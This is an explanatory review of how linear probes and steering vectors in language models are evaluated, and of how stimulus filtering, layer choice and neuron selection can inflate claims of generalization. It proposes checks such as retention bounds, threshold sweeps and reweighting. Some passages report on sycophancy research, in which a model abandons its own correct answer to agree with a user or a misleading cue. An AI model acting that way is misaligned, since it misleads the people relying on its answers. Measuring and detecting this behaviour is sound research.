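In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and specific truth directions coexist. They built sets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 within each type and transferred well between types. They chose the layer and the kind of probe based on how well probes transferred between these sets, which makes the transfer look a little better than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

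The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better on a set in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie in that set, because it violates the user's expectation. A probe for factual truth should therefore score near 0 on it, so the low score depends on the definition of lying and isn't simply a failure to generalize.

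Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

One probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single type of truth just fails to find it. But a joint probe could also be a sum of separate directions, one or more for each set, like the gender probe in the imaginary six-word model. Only testing the probe on a type of truth left out of the joint training can distinguish a general direction from such a sum.

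Their other main result is a measure of similarity between two probes that predicts almost perfectly how well one will do on the other's data (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The close fit is not very surprising, because the measure is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test set's own probe is nearly always right, so any probe whose scores agree with it must do well. The comparison is still a useful warning about plain cosines, since two probes can be almost at right angles and yet classify alike if they differ mostly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary. This may partly explain the near-right angle that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts.

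There is also a theoretical reason to expect some general direction. If true statements in the training data tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, separating true from false helps a model predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on such data. The model first memorized individual facts and only later began to separate true and false statements linearly.

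### Sycophancy, hierarchies and grammar

Directions for several concepts other than truth transfer partly. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, and computed a difference of means between cases where it gave in to the cue and cases where it resisted. To test each direction, they averaged the directions from three of the four source datasets and applied the result to the fourth.

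Across five instruction-tuned models, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 for Mistral to 0.82 for Qwen, and the directions beat random ones in all 116 combinations of bias, dataset and model. The directions often did not transfer from one bias to another. On Llama, the direction for a user's suggested answer pointed partly against the direction for an answer the model had supposedly already given.

A direction like this could just detect hard questions, on which a model gives in more easily. Gupta and colleagues tested this in the base versions of the models, using the tuned models' behaviour as labels. The average AUROC over four model families was 0.70 with a suggested answer in the prompt and 0.54 without it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result in the base models.

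The division between domains is sharper for hierarchies of concepts. The linear maps that Sakata and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B found the right parent in unseen branches from 52% of the time for research topics to 93% for organizations. The information lies in subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. Each domain tends to have its own subspace, but the concepts are arranged in much the same way in each. The evidence therefore supports a recurring pattern rather than a single "is a kind of" direction that works for both athletes and cities.

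Grammaticality directions seem to generalize more broadly. Difference-of-means probes for grammaticality work across a wide range of grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. Other properties that tend to go with being grammatical don't fully explain why the probes can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

### How far do the scores fall?

| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | Score | For comparison |
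|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann, last layer | Affirmative statements on other topics | Negated scientific facts | 41% accuracy | 83% on affirmative facts |
| Poulis and colleagues, layers 4–10 | Affirmative statements about cities | Negated statements about cities | AUROC near 0 | Near 1 on affirmative statements |
| Poulis and colleagues, layer 25 | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | AUROC 0.57 | 0.82 when trained on five cities |
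| Ying and colleagues | Five types of truth | Sycophantic lying | AUROC about 0.55 | Above 0.95 when trained on sycophantic lying |
| Gupta and colleagues | Three datasets with a misleading cue | A fourth dataset with the same cue | AUROC 0.69 to 0.82 | About 0.50 for random directions |

The scores are on different scales and are compared against different baselines. The most informative baseline is a probe trained on the new material, because a low score could otherwise mean only that the new material is harder. Compared with such a probe, the two-city probe scores 0.25 lower, and the truth probes score at least 0.40 lower on sycophantic lying.

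Changing the topic within one kind of sentence lowers performance only slightly. Performance drops much more with negation, with statements that require several steps, and when the truth conflicts with what the user wants. A study that holds out only topics will therefore tend to report good generalization.

Successful transfer between two datasets built the same way does not rule out a bias they share, because a probe that detects only their format can score well on both, even if their topics differ. Azaria and Mitchell's affirmative statements are a documented example. The four datasets in Gupta and colleagues' study contain different questions but share the cue wording and the rule for selecting questions. Ying and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to write the statements for four of their five types of truth, so the false statements might share a style. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation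 for the transfer, though, because the ethical statements came from another source and also transferred.

A direction that fails to transfer can still represent a feature linearly over the original set. For example, a direction at layer 7 that separates true from false affirmative statements about cities represents a feature linearly over those statements, under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose. But the direction reverses when the statements contain "not", which suggests that the feature is the association between a city and a country. A paper that calls this feature truth is describing a different evaluation distribution from the one it tested.

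## Does changing the model's activations avoid the problem?

A probe can pick up a signal that the model never uses. Steering looks like stronger evidence because it is an experiment in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. If adding a gender vector turns "king" into "queen", the rest of the model must respond to that vector. A probe that has only learned the layout of its texts doesn't show that the model responds to the signal it detects.

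Changing the model's activations only partly avoids the problem, because researchers still choose which texts to steer, which words to score, and the layer and strength of the intervention. Each choice can favour success. Adding a vector can also change the output by pushing the activations to values they don't normally take, so even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model uses that direction without the intervention.

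### The same push for every sentence

In their 2023 experiment, Park and colleagues steered the model's activations on the 15 "king" texts and scored the results on four chosen words ("king", "queen", "King" and "Queen"). As the steering strength α rose from 0 to 0.4, the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king", as intended.

At the last layer, however, the softmax formula fixes the size of the change in advance. If v is the steering vector, adding αv to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by

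α v·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The text x doesn't appear in this expression, so the gender vector raises the log-odds by exactly the same amount in all 15 texts, as it would in any other text. On this measure the 15 texts amount to one observation, and keeping only texts where "king" ranks first changes only their starting log-odds. That observation also repeats the word-pair test, which measures the same projection, v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The steering version is slightly more lenient because it uses the average of all 11 gender pairs, probably including "king" and "queen", and leaves none out.

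The formula doesn't settle in advance which word comes out on top, because that depends on every other token in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues list the five most probable tokens after "Long live the" at each strength. The table shows where each token ranks, with a dash when it is outside the top five (the underscore is a token too):

| Token | No steering | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
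|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| King | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| queen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| lady | – | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| woman | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| women | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| _ | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – |

"Queen" and "queen" were already third and fourth before any steering, so the vector had to move them only a short way. They also swapped places between 0.1 and 0.2, so the gender vector changed the odds of a capital letter for this word. The plots don't show this because they measure capitalization only with "King" and "king".

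The results were less clear for two other texts. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token at 0.2 is "em", the start of words like "emperor", and "queen" becomes the top token only at 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never becomes the top token. The top token at 0.2 is "her", which Park and colleagues count among the words that reflect the concept. But "her" was already fourth before steering, where a pronoun makes no sense, so it is probably the first piece of "hereditary". If so, the vector promoted "hereditary" because its first token is also a feminine pronoun. Measured by the log-odds of "queen" over "king", steering is equally successful on all three texts.

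### When the odds stay put and the probabilities don't

In 2026, Park and colleagues objected to this way of measuring success, which three of the four had used in 2023. They pointed out that the log-odds between chosen words can stay fixed while the rest of the distribution changes completely. Suppose steering lowers the probability of "king" from 0.50 to 0.005, "King" from 0.05 to 0.0005, and "queen" from 0.05 to 0.0045. The odds of "King" over "king" are unchanged and the odds of "queen" over "king" are nine times higher, but 99% of the probability is now on other words.

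Their alternative, dual steering, is designed to limit this kind of spillover. Ordinary steering adds a probe's weight vector β to the context embedding λ. Dual steering adds it to the average unembedding vector under the model's current prediction,

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

and looks for the context embedding that produces the new average. In practice, it takes many small steps Δλ, each of which approximately solves

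Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = ε β

where ε is a small number and the covariance weights each token by its current probability. The 2023 steering vector came from a similar formula, but with one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary. Here the matrix changes as the prediction changes.

Park and colleagues prove that among all embeddings with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. In their example, the text is "He is my" and the concept is gender. Ideal steering would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The proof that dual steering comes as close to this as possible also assumes that the split between male and female is the same in every word pair.

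To measure off-target change, they merge the two words of each pair into one item, so that moving from "father" to "mother" counts as no change. They then track three quantities:

- the total probability of all the words in the pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the merged distributions before and after steering
- how far the items change rank, with more weight on items that were probable at the start.

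One of Park and colleagues' texts ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs, which adds the probe vector directly, gives a lot of probability to "to" along the way. Dual steering moves probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It also did better overall on all three measures, for both the language model and an image model. But Park and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 vectors, so the size of the spillover in the earlier experiment is still unknown.

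They also explain that ordinary steering works well when nearly all the probability lies on the words in the pairs and the direction is suitable, because steering then mostly moves probability from one form to the other. The test texts had passed the 0.7 rule, and a prediction filter like this favours texts that meet the probability condition.

A simple model shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose steering multiplies the weight of every target word by some factor, divides the weight of every base word by the same factor, and leaves other tokens alone. Let B, T and N be the initial probabilities of base words, target words and everything else. When the two forms become equally likely, the words in the pairs have a total probability of

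2√(BT) / (2√(BT) + N)

With B = 0.95, T = 0.04 and N = 0.01, the total of B and T falls only from 99% to 97%. With B = 0.70, T = 0.04 and N = 0.26, it falls from 74% to 56%. Both texts could pass the 0.7 rule, so the filter makes clean steering more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Park and colleagues don't report how either method performs on the texts that the filter removed.

Each run ends once the concept probability reaches 0.9999, because beyond that point both methods usually put all the probability on a single token. This is sensible for comparing the paths, but it leaves out what happens when a user steers too hard.

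Spillover is a general problem for interventions. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared several families of methods by how thoroughly each one changes the target property and how little it disturbs others. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, and nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. A successful linear intervention can therefore show that a direction has an effect without showing that the concept is best described as linear.

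### Choosing the layer and the strength

Steering a middle layer is a more serious test because several nonlinear steps separate the vector from the output, so the result isn't mathematically guaranteed. But researchers can try dozens of layers and any vector length, which gives them many chances to find a setting that works.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examines this problem in 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The vector for Paris, for example, is the average of the activations for a few sentences such as "We flew into Paris in spring", minus the average for neutral sentences. The researchers add this vector to the model's activations while it processes neutral prompts. They then compare the gain in log-probability for "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French" with the gain for a matching set of words about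 Tokyo.

Wu and colleagues first built a deliberately naive version, with vectors at their original length, one fixed layer and multiplier, and a score based only on the first token. In the Qwen3 models, the effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made larger models look easier to steer. But the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same multiplier was more than twice as strong an intervention in some models as in others. They say that the steering literature doesn't claim larger models are easier to steer, and that they wanted to show how easily someone could reach that conclusion.

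The corrected version sets each vector's length to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. It chooses the layer and strength using 18 of the 24 concepts, scores the other six, and repeats this until every concept has been scored. A concept passes if its vector favours its own words, the control concept's vector does the opposite, and random vectors do neither. The table gives the share of concepts that passed.

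| Qwen3 model | Layer and strength picked by hand | Chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

With the hand-picked setting, steering appears to get harder as models grow, the opposite of the naive result. With the corrected procedure, the average effect is positive at every size. It rises by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), a trend that is no longer statistically significant.

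That interval is too narrow because it reflects variation between concepts but not between models. The five models' average effects are 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. A straight line fitted to five numbers this scattered has an interval of about plus or minus four. Wu and colleagues get a similar range, −2.87 to 4.05, in a second analysis with fewer prompts. The audit shows that the apparent growth was unreliable, but it could easily have missed a real trend.

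Testing on held-out concepts also can't correct for the choice of concepts. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 17.4 for people, but 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstractions such as freedom. Steering only objects would therefore give an average effect nearly three times as large as steering only abstractions. The scored words can also appear in the sentences that define the vector, as in "Paris is the capital of France". Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out as a future check.

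Stronger steering isn't always better. At a strength of 0.2, the Paris vector led Llama-3.1-8B to write a fluent story with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the model produced "Paris France Paris France" over and over.

The best layer for steering varies between concepts and models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering Gemma-2-2B at a late layer changed its factual answers, but steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect. Billa predicts where steering will work with the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's and checks whether the most probable token is the right answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each and matching sentence templates, the highest logit lens score at any layer predicted how well steering worked (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 in five models). The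 correlation was only 0.18 across five less uniform sets of prompts, so the relationship was visible only when the stimuli were alike in everything but the concept.

Billa's figures also show that a correctness filter would raise this score. At its best layer, the logit lens gave the right answer for 28% of Gemma's geography prompts, including 47% of those the model answered correctly and 1% of the rest. For sequences such as the days of the week, filtering would raise the score from 71% to 91%. Part of the increase is automatic, because the best layers are among the last few of the model's 26, where the top-ranked token is often the one the model goes on to output.

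### The best neuron in the sample

Some studies look for a concept in a single neuron instead of a direction, so the researchers must also choose which neuron to use. Wu and colleagues selected the neurons that best separated each concept from the others. In a representative model, the separation was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used for selection, but only about 2 on new examples. If the activations were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the two averages would correctly classify 99.9% of the selection examples and 84% of the new ones. For several concepts, the chosen neuron did worse on new examples than neurons chosen for meaningless pseudo-concepts.

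One would expect a drop like this after choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of candidates. Even if 10,000 scores were pure noise, the highest would typically be almost four standard deviations above the mean. Forcing one of the neurons to stay active also failed to produce the concept and degraded the text, whereas adding a direction across many neurons did produce the concept.

The rule for selecting neurons can also determine the shape of the result. Wu and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "The number is 17", with numbers from 1 to 40, and ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number. Every neuron at the top of the ranking was monotonic, meaning that its activation steadily rose or fell as the number grew. But the rule could not have selected a neuron that responds most strongly in the middle of the range and equally weakly at both ends, because such a neuron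 has a linear correlation of zero.

When they instead ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted, they found bell-shaped number neurons in every model. These made up 43% of the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.1-70B but none of the top 30 in several Qwen models. Any study that selects features by a linear score and then reports that the features are linear can miss nonlinear features in the same way.

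The most consistent result in the audit came from linear probes, which involve no steering. In all 17 models, the probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities that were not in their training data. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to not having to choose a neuron or intervention strength. However, the audit did not vary the list of 45 cities, so the result could still be weaker for small towns.

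### One vector, many inputs

An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different inputs. If steering moves half the inputs by +3 and the other half by −1, the average is +1. This can't happen to the log-odds of "queen" over "king" at the last layer, because steering shifts them by the same amount for every text, but it is common in middle layers.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from the score of the answer showing the trait, and measured how this difference changed with steering strength. The effects varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering moved the difference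 in the wrong direction for almost half the questions.

Part of the reason is that the vectors encode more than the trait. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", which removed the obvious shortcut from the average. Steering still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured one differed between datasets.

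Steering vectors also transferred better to a new prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a drawback for a method meant to make models behave in ways they normally don't.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined whether the stimuli in 36 such datasets explain why steering is unreliable. Each steering vector was again a difference of means, equal to the average of one activation difference per question. When these individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and shifted the model's answers the wrong way on fewer questions.

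Braun also built vectors for the same trait from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the trait's only direction.

Steering and probing also depend on much the same property of the stimuli. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared 38 datasets in six models. For each dataset, they divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance within the groups. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well the steering vector worked on held-out questions from the same dataset.

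Some of this correlation may come from length, because groups that lie further apart produce a longer vector, which changes the activations more at the same multiplier. Length can't explain all of it, because the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector predicted steering almost as well, and cosine doesn't depend on the vector's length. Steering is therefore likely to work well on datasets where a difference-of-means probe does well, so the two successes are not independent evidence. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether removing ambiguous examples would make a vector work better or only make its dataset look cleaner.

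## Which checks would show how much selection matters?

Probing and steering can succeed for the same reason, so researchers have to test separately how much a result depends on their choice of stimuli. Most of these tests use material they already have.

Suppose researchers want to know whether OLMo-7B represents the difference between past and present tense as a direction. They fit a linear probe on contexts where the model is about to output a verb and assigns high probability to one tense. On new contexts that pass the same filter, the probe is 99% accurate. They now want to know how accurate it would be without the filter.

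### Counting from the start

Lee and colleagues ask researchers to name the model, location, feature and evaluation distribution. In the tense study, the researchers can do this before running the model. The location is layer 16 of 32, just before the verb, so the verb can't reveal its tense. The feature is the tense of that verb. The evaluation distribution is every position in a sample of web pages where the writer's next word is a present-tense or past-tense verb. The researchers also set a maximum error of 10%.

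They then draw a million positions at random and count what each step leaves.

| Step | Positions left | Share of eligible positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions in web text | 1,000,000 | – |
| The writer's next word is a present or past verb | 100,000 | 100% |
| Both forms of the verb are single tokens | 60,000 | 60% |
| The model's top three tokens are verbs of one tense, with a total probability of at least 0.7 | 5,000 | 5% |

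They publish all 100,000 eligible positions, with the verb, its tense and the step that removed each one. They also give the counts for each tense, because a filter that removes more past than present verbs changes the proportion of each. At another 1,200 positions, the model confidently predicts a verb but the writer used an adverb or something else. They list these positions separately because they have no correct tense.

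Some recent work keeps records of this kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the obscure facts they know, drops a question if a smaller reference model answers it correctly and a larger one doesn't. The paper reports that this rule removes about 15% of the candidates that reach it. Huynh generated 200,000 candidate items for the word game, chose 1,000 by a stated rule that didn't use any model's performance, and described both the selected and unselected items.

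*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found that language models often rationalize another system's wrong actions, based on 20 cases per model. But the logs don't describe the selection of cases in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking. By the paper's own account, nobody can now tell how much of the rationalization rate is due to which cases were chosen.

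### What the dropped items could hide

Suppose a reader knows only the retention rate r and the accuracy a on the kept items. Let u be the unknown accuracy on the dropped ones. The accuracy on all eligible items is then

A = ra + (1 − r)u

Since u lies somewhere between 0 and 1,

ra ≤ A ≤ ra + 1 − r

The tense study kept 5% of eligible positions (r = 0.05) and reached 99% accuracy on them (a = 0.99), so the accuracy on all eligible positions could be anything from 5% to almost 100%. The width of this range is 1 − r, so a better score on the kept items doesn't make it narrower. A study with 99% accuracy on its kept items would have to keep at least 91% of the eligible ones to guarantee 90% accuracy overall.

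Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the dropped contexts are no easier than the kept ones, which is reasonable for a confidence filter, the upper limit falls to 99%. If the probe does at least as well on the dropped contexts as guessing between two equally common tenses, the lower limit rises to 52%. This second assumption is riskier, because some truth probes scored far below chance on negated statements.

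Sakata and colleagues report enough to try the calculation on real data. Their filter for Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% of places and 44% of research topics, and their linear maps found the right parent for 68% of the test items for places and 52% for topics. Accuracy without the filter would then lie between 61% and 71% for places, and between 23% and 79% for topics. These ranges are rough, because the retention rates cover only the lowest level of each hierarchy and the accuracies cover several levels.

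The bounds are meaningful only after researchers decide which items are eligible. Sakata and colleagues could reasonably leave out topics that the model never learned about. If all million positions in the tense study counted as candidates, r would be 0.5% and the lower limit would be close to zero, even though most of those positions come before a word with no tense, where the probe has no correct answer to give.

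Researchers should decide which contexts are eligible from the text, before they see any results. Otherwise they could call every difficult context ineligible and report a retention rate near 100%. Some contexts will be doubtful under any rule, such as "They put", which could be present or past, and "Every summer they", which allows either tense. The simplest solution is to report the result with and without them.

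The bounds are mainly useful to readers who don't have the dropped items. The researchers have them and can run the probe on all 95,000. The single-token rule doesn't prevent this, because the activation before a verb exists however many tokens the verb has. Running the probe also takes little extra compute, since the filter already required running the model on every candidate and the researchers could have saved the activations then.

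### Lowering the threshold

A threshold sweep repeats the test with looser and looser filters. The probe should stay the same throughout, since refitting it at each step would change the direction and the test set together. Because each set contains the previous one, the accuracy on the newly admitted items is

(r₂a₂ − r₁a₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and a₁ describe the stricter filter and r₂ and a₂ the looser one. The table shows two invented outcomes that look identical at the original threshold. Its last row removes the single-token rule as well.

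| Minimum total probability | Retention | Outcome A: all kept | Outcome A: newly admitted | Outcome B: all kept | Outcome B: newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 96% | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| No filter | 100% | 88% | 86% | 55% | 48% |

In outcome A, the probe misses the 90% target but works nearly everywhere. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because a writer's choice of tense is sometimes arbitrary. If people who see the same contexts guess the tense correctly 92% of the time, a probe at 88% is close to the ceiling.

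In outcome B, the claim holds only for confident contexts, not for all eligible ones. A nonlinear probe on the same activations can help show whether this is also evidence against linear structure. If the nonlinear probe scores 85%, the activations contain the information but a linear probe can't read it, which counts against linear structure. If the nonlinear probe also scores about 50%, the model may not represent the tense in those other contexts at all, so the result only narrows the claim.

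The nonlinear probe has to be a good one. When Sakata and colleagues replaced their linear maps with a small neural network, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.34. A network that can approximate a linear map should be able to do about as well as one, so the low score probably reflects how they trained it. It isn't strong evidence that the hierarchy lacks nonlinear structure.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the last step of such a sweep. They tested whether tools that read activations help predict how a prompt edit changes a model's behaviour. They used three filters to remove confounded or unstable cases, then repeated the analysis without the filters. The tools gave no advantage in the main analysis, and removing the filters didn't change the paper's conclusions.

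The spam task in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* would suit a full sweep. The paper calls its threshold permissive and suggests that future work filter emails with a second probe, trained on the difference between activations for "The following email is spam" and "The following email is not spam". This might better measure what the model believes. But it would also use one readout of the activations to select the emails for testing another, which could inflate the accuracy.

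Steering studies also need a sweep across contexts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that most increases a concept in each of several contexts. It used neutral contexts, because even random directions line up with the concept in contexts that already express it. The directions kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment in other contexts. A study that steers only texts that already express the concept could therefore attribute a property of those texts to its vector.

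### Taking the label from the writer

The sweep needs a label for every context, including those where the model is unsure or wrong. In the tense study, the labels come from the verb the writer used.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) took most of their tense labels from sentences that linguists had annotated. They dropped sentences with more than one tense or an unclear one, and used GPT-4o to write more examples of rare forms, for a total of 1,543 sentences. They tested on 281 sentences from a different source. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the best linear probe for tense had an F1 score of 1.0 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

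None of these labels depends on the tested model's predictions, so they avoid the circularity of a prediction filter. But a probe can still succeed by recognizing individual words. The probes scored above 0.9 even at the embedding layer, before the model has combined information across words. Each probe's input is a sum over the whole sentence, and words such as "was" and "will" reveal the tense by themselves. The tense study avoids this by using text that stops before the verb, although an earlier verb in the same passage may still strongly suggest the tense.

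*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) instead sorts its examples by the model's own answers, to study what the model "believes", including when the model is wrong. That is a legitimate question, but the result then concerns the model's judgement of validity, not validity itself.

The two kinds of label are most informative where they disagree. After "Yesterday she", readers expect a past-tense verb. If the model predicts "walks" but the probe at layer 16 still indicates the past, the model has linear information about the correct tense that doesn't reach its output. If the probe indicates the present, it may just be reading the word that the model is about to produce. The researchers should then rename the feature, though the result is still compatible with linear structure. A good model rarely makes such tense errors, so the test needs a large sample.

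### Giving the missing kinds more weight

Survey researchers often correct for nonresponse by giving more weight to respondents from groups that respond less often. The same method works for stimuli. Each kept item gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being kept.

Suppose 60,000 of the eligible positions precede common verbs and 40,000 precede rare ones. The filter keeps 8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, which gives 4,800 and 200 positions. The probe is right on all 4,800 and on 150 of the 200, for an accuracy of 99%. Common verbs get a weight of 12.5 and rare ones a weight of 200, so the corrected accuracy is

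(4,800 × 12.5 + 150 × 200) / (4,800 × 12.5 + 200 × 200) = 90%

A drop like this shows that the probe works less well for rare verbs, which narrows the claim. It is evidence against linear structure only if a nonlinear probe does much better on the same verbs. The corrected figure is less precise than the original because 200 contexts now represent 40,000.

A more serious problem is that the corrected figure would be 90% in both invented outcomes of the sweep, although the true accuracy was 88% in one and 55% in the other. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) state two assumptions behind such corrections in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, and the tense study breaks one or the other.

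The first assumption, conditional independence, requires the kept contexts to be like the dropped ones in every respect that affects accuracy, once the weights account for verb frequency. They aren't, because the filter kept the rare verbs that were easy for the model to predict. Including the model's confidence in the weights would address this but violate the second assumption, common support, which requires every kind of item to have some chance of being kept. Contexts below the threshold have no chance, so no kept item can represent them.

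Reweighting can therefore correct an uneven sample of topics or verbs, but it can't undo a strict cutoff. Liu and colleagues also derive a bound for cases where researchers observe only some of the causes of selection. The bound weights the data by the observed causes and assumes the worst about the others. In tests on synthetic data and medical records, it came close to the true error. It still needs common support, so it can't handle a strict cutoff either. Keeping a random tenth of the contexts that fail the filter would help, because every eligible context would then have a known chance of being in the sample.

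### Matching on frequency

Past and present verb forms may also differ in how common they are, which can distort the direction. To check, the researchers can pair each past context with a present one whose verb form is about equally common, then refit the probe.

If the new probe works as well as the old one, frequency wasn't the explanation. If the old direction fails on the frequency-matched set but a new linear probe succeeds, the study found the wrong direction, but tense may still be represented linearly. If a linear probe performs at chance on the matched set while a nonlinear one succeeds, that would undermine the claim that tense is represented linearly. If the probe works for common verbs of both tenses but not for rare ones, the claim holds only for common verbs.

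Psycholinguists have long chosen words this way and have found how it can go wrong. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) used data on how well people recognized 1,081 spoken words in noise. They looked for two lists of 50 words, matched on frequency, with one list made up of words that sound like few others and the other of words that sound like many. When they used the recognition results to choose the lists, they could make having many similar-sounding words appear to help recognition or to hurt it. Lists matched at random often missed effects that were present in the full set. Regression, which keeps all the selected words and adjusts for frequency statistically, detected real effects more often.

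The tense study could therefore use regression on all its contexts, or draw many matched sets instead of one. *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions*, a study of reading, picks words at random, pairs each with its best match from the other group, and repeats this to simulate many experiments. With a thousand matched sets, the tense study could report the whole spread of accuracies, and any one favourable set would have little influence.

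Papers that use matched lists should also show how closely the lists match. *A database of words and pictures for investigating phonological-semantic processing* reports averages and ranges for its matched items instead of significance tests, which can't prove that two lists match. It also reports the average and range for its filter, which keeps only items that more than half of people name consistently. The kept items averaged 82% consistency, with a range of 54% to 100%, which is more informative than the cutoff alone.

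Even in this field, studies differ in what they control for. *The Elephant in the Room* reviewed 116 studies of how the brain processes figurative language. Of these, 69 controlled for word frequency and 28 controlled for how predictable a word is from its context, the closest human counterpart of a model's confidence.

### Small pools, closed data and too many choices

Matching quickly shrinks a stimulus set. The 2023 study by Park and colleagues had only 47 single-token pairs for verbs and their past forms, and matching might leave 20. The tense study has more material to draw on because it measures contexts, but a study of unembedding vectors can't add verbs that the model splits into several tokens. With such small sets, using regression and reporting wide error bars is more honest than relying on a perfectly matched list.

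Counting frequencies is practical when the training data is public. Merullo and colleagues searched OLMo's data for about 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors. Co-occurrence counts from an existing index of the same data had a 0.99 correlation with theirs, so many studies could skip the search. For a closed model, researchers have to use counts from another corpus and hope it is similar. Testing on text written after training ended can rule out memorized passages, but it can't supply the missing counts.

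These checks also give researchers more ways to find a result they like. Five thresholds, 32 layers, two rules for ambiguous verbs and three ways of matching make 960 analyses. They should choose one as the main analysis before they see any accuracies, and pick the layer using separate web pages. They can then report the others as checks on it. Permuted labels and a second dataset are still necessary, because none of the 960 analyses tests for separation that arises by chance or for a cue that the whole sample shares.

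Huynh set a good example by fixing the items and the main scoring rule before running any language model, and by describing the measurements themselves as post hoc. Huynh also reports every finding under three scoring rules, which agreed on the model's choice only about 60% of the time, and points out any finding that holds under just one. Wu and colleagues instead tested all four combinations of two ways of scaling a steering vector and two ways of choosing the layer and strength, while keeping the concepts and the measure of success the same. None of the combinations showed a significant trend with model size, so the apparent trend in their naive version didn't come from any single choice.

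Researchers can still recover some of the numbers missing from published work. Park and colleagues released the code for their 2026 study, and both Gemma-3-4B and C4 are public, so anyone could rerun the 0.7 rule with a counter to find out how many of the 2.56 million candidate contexts it kept.
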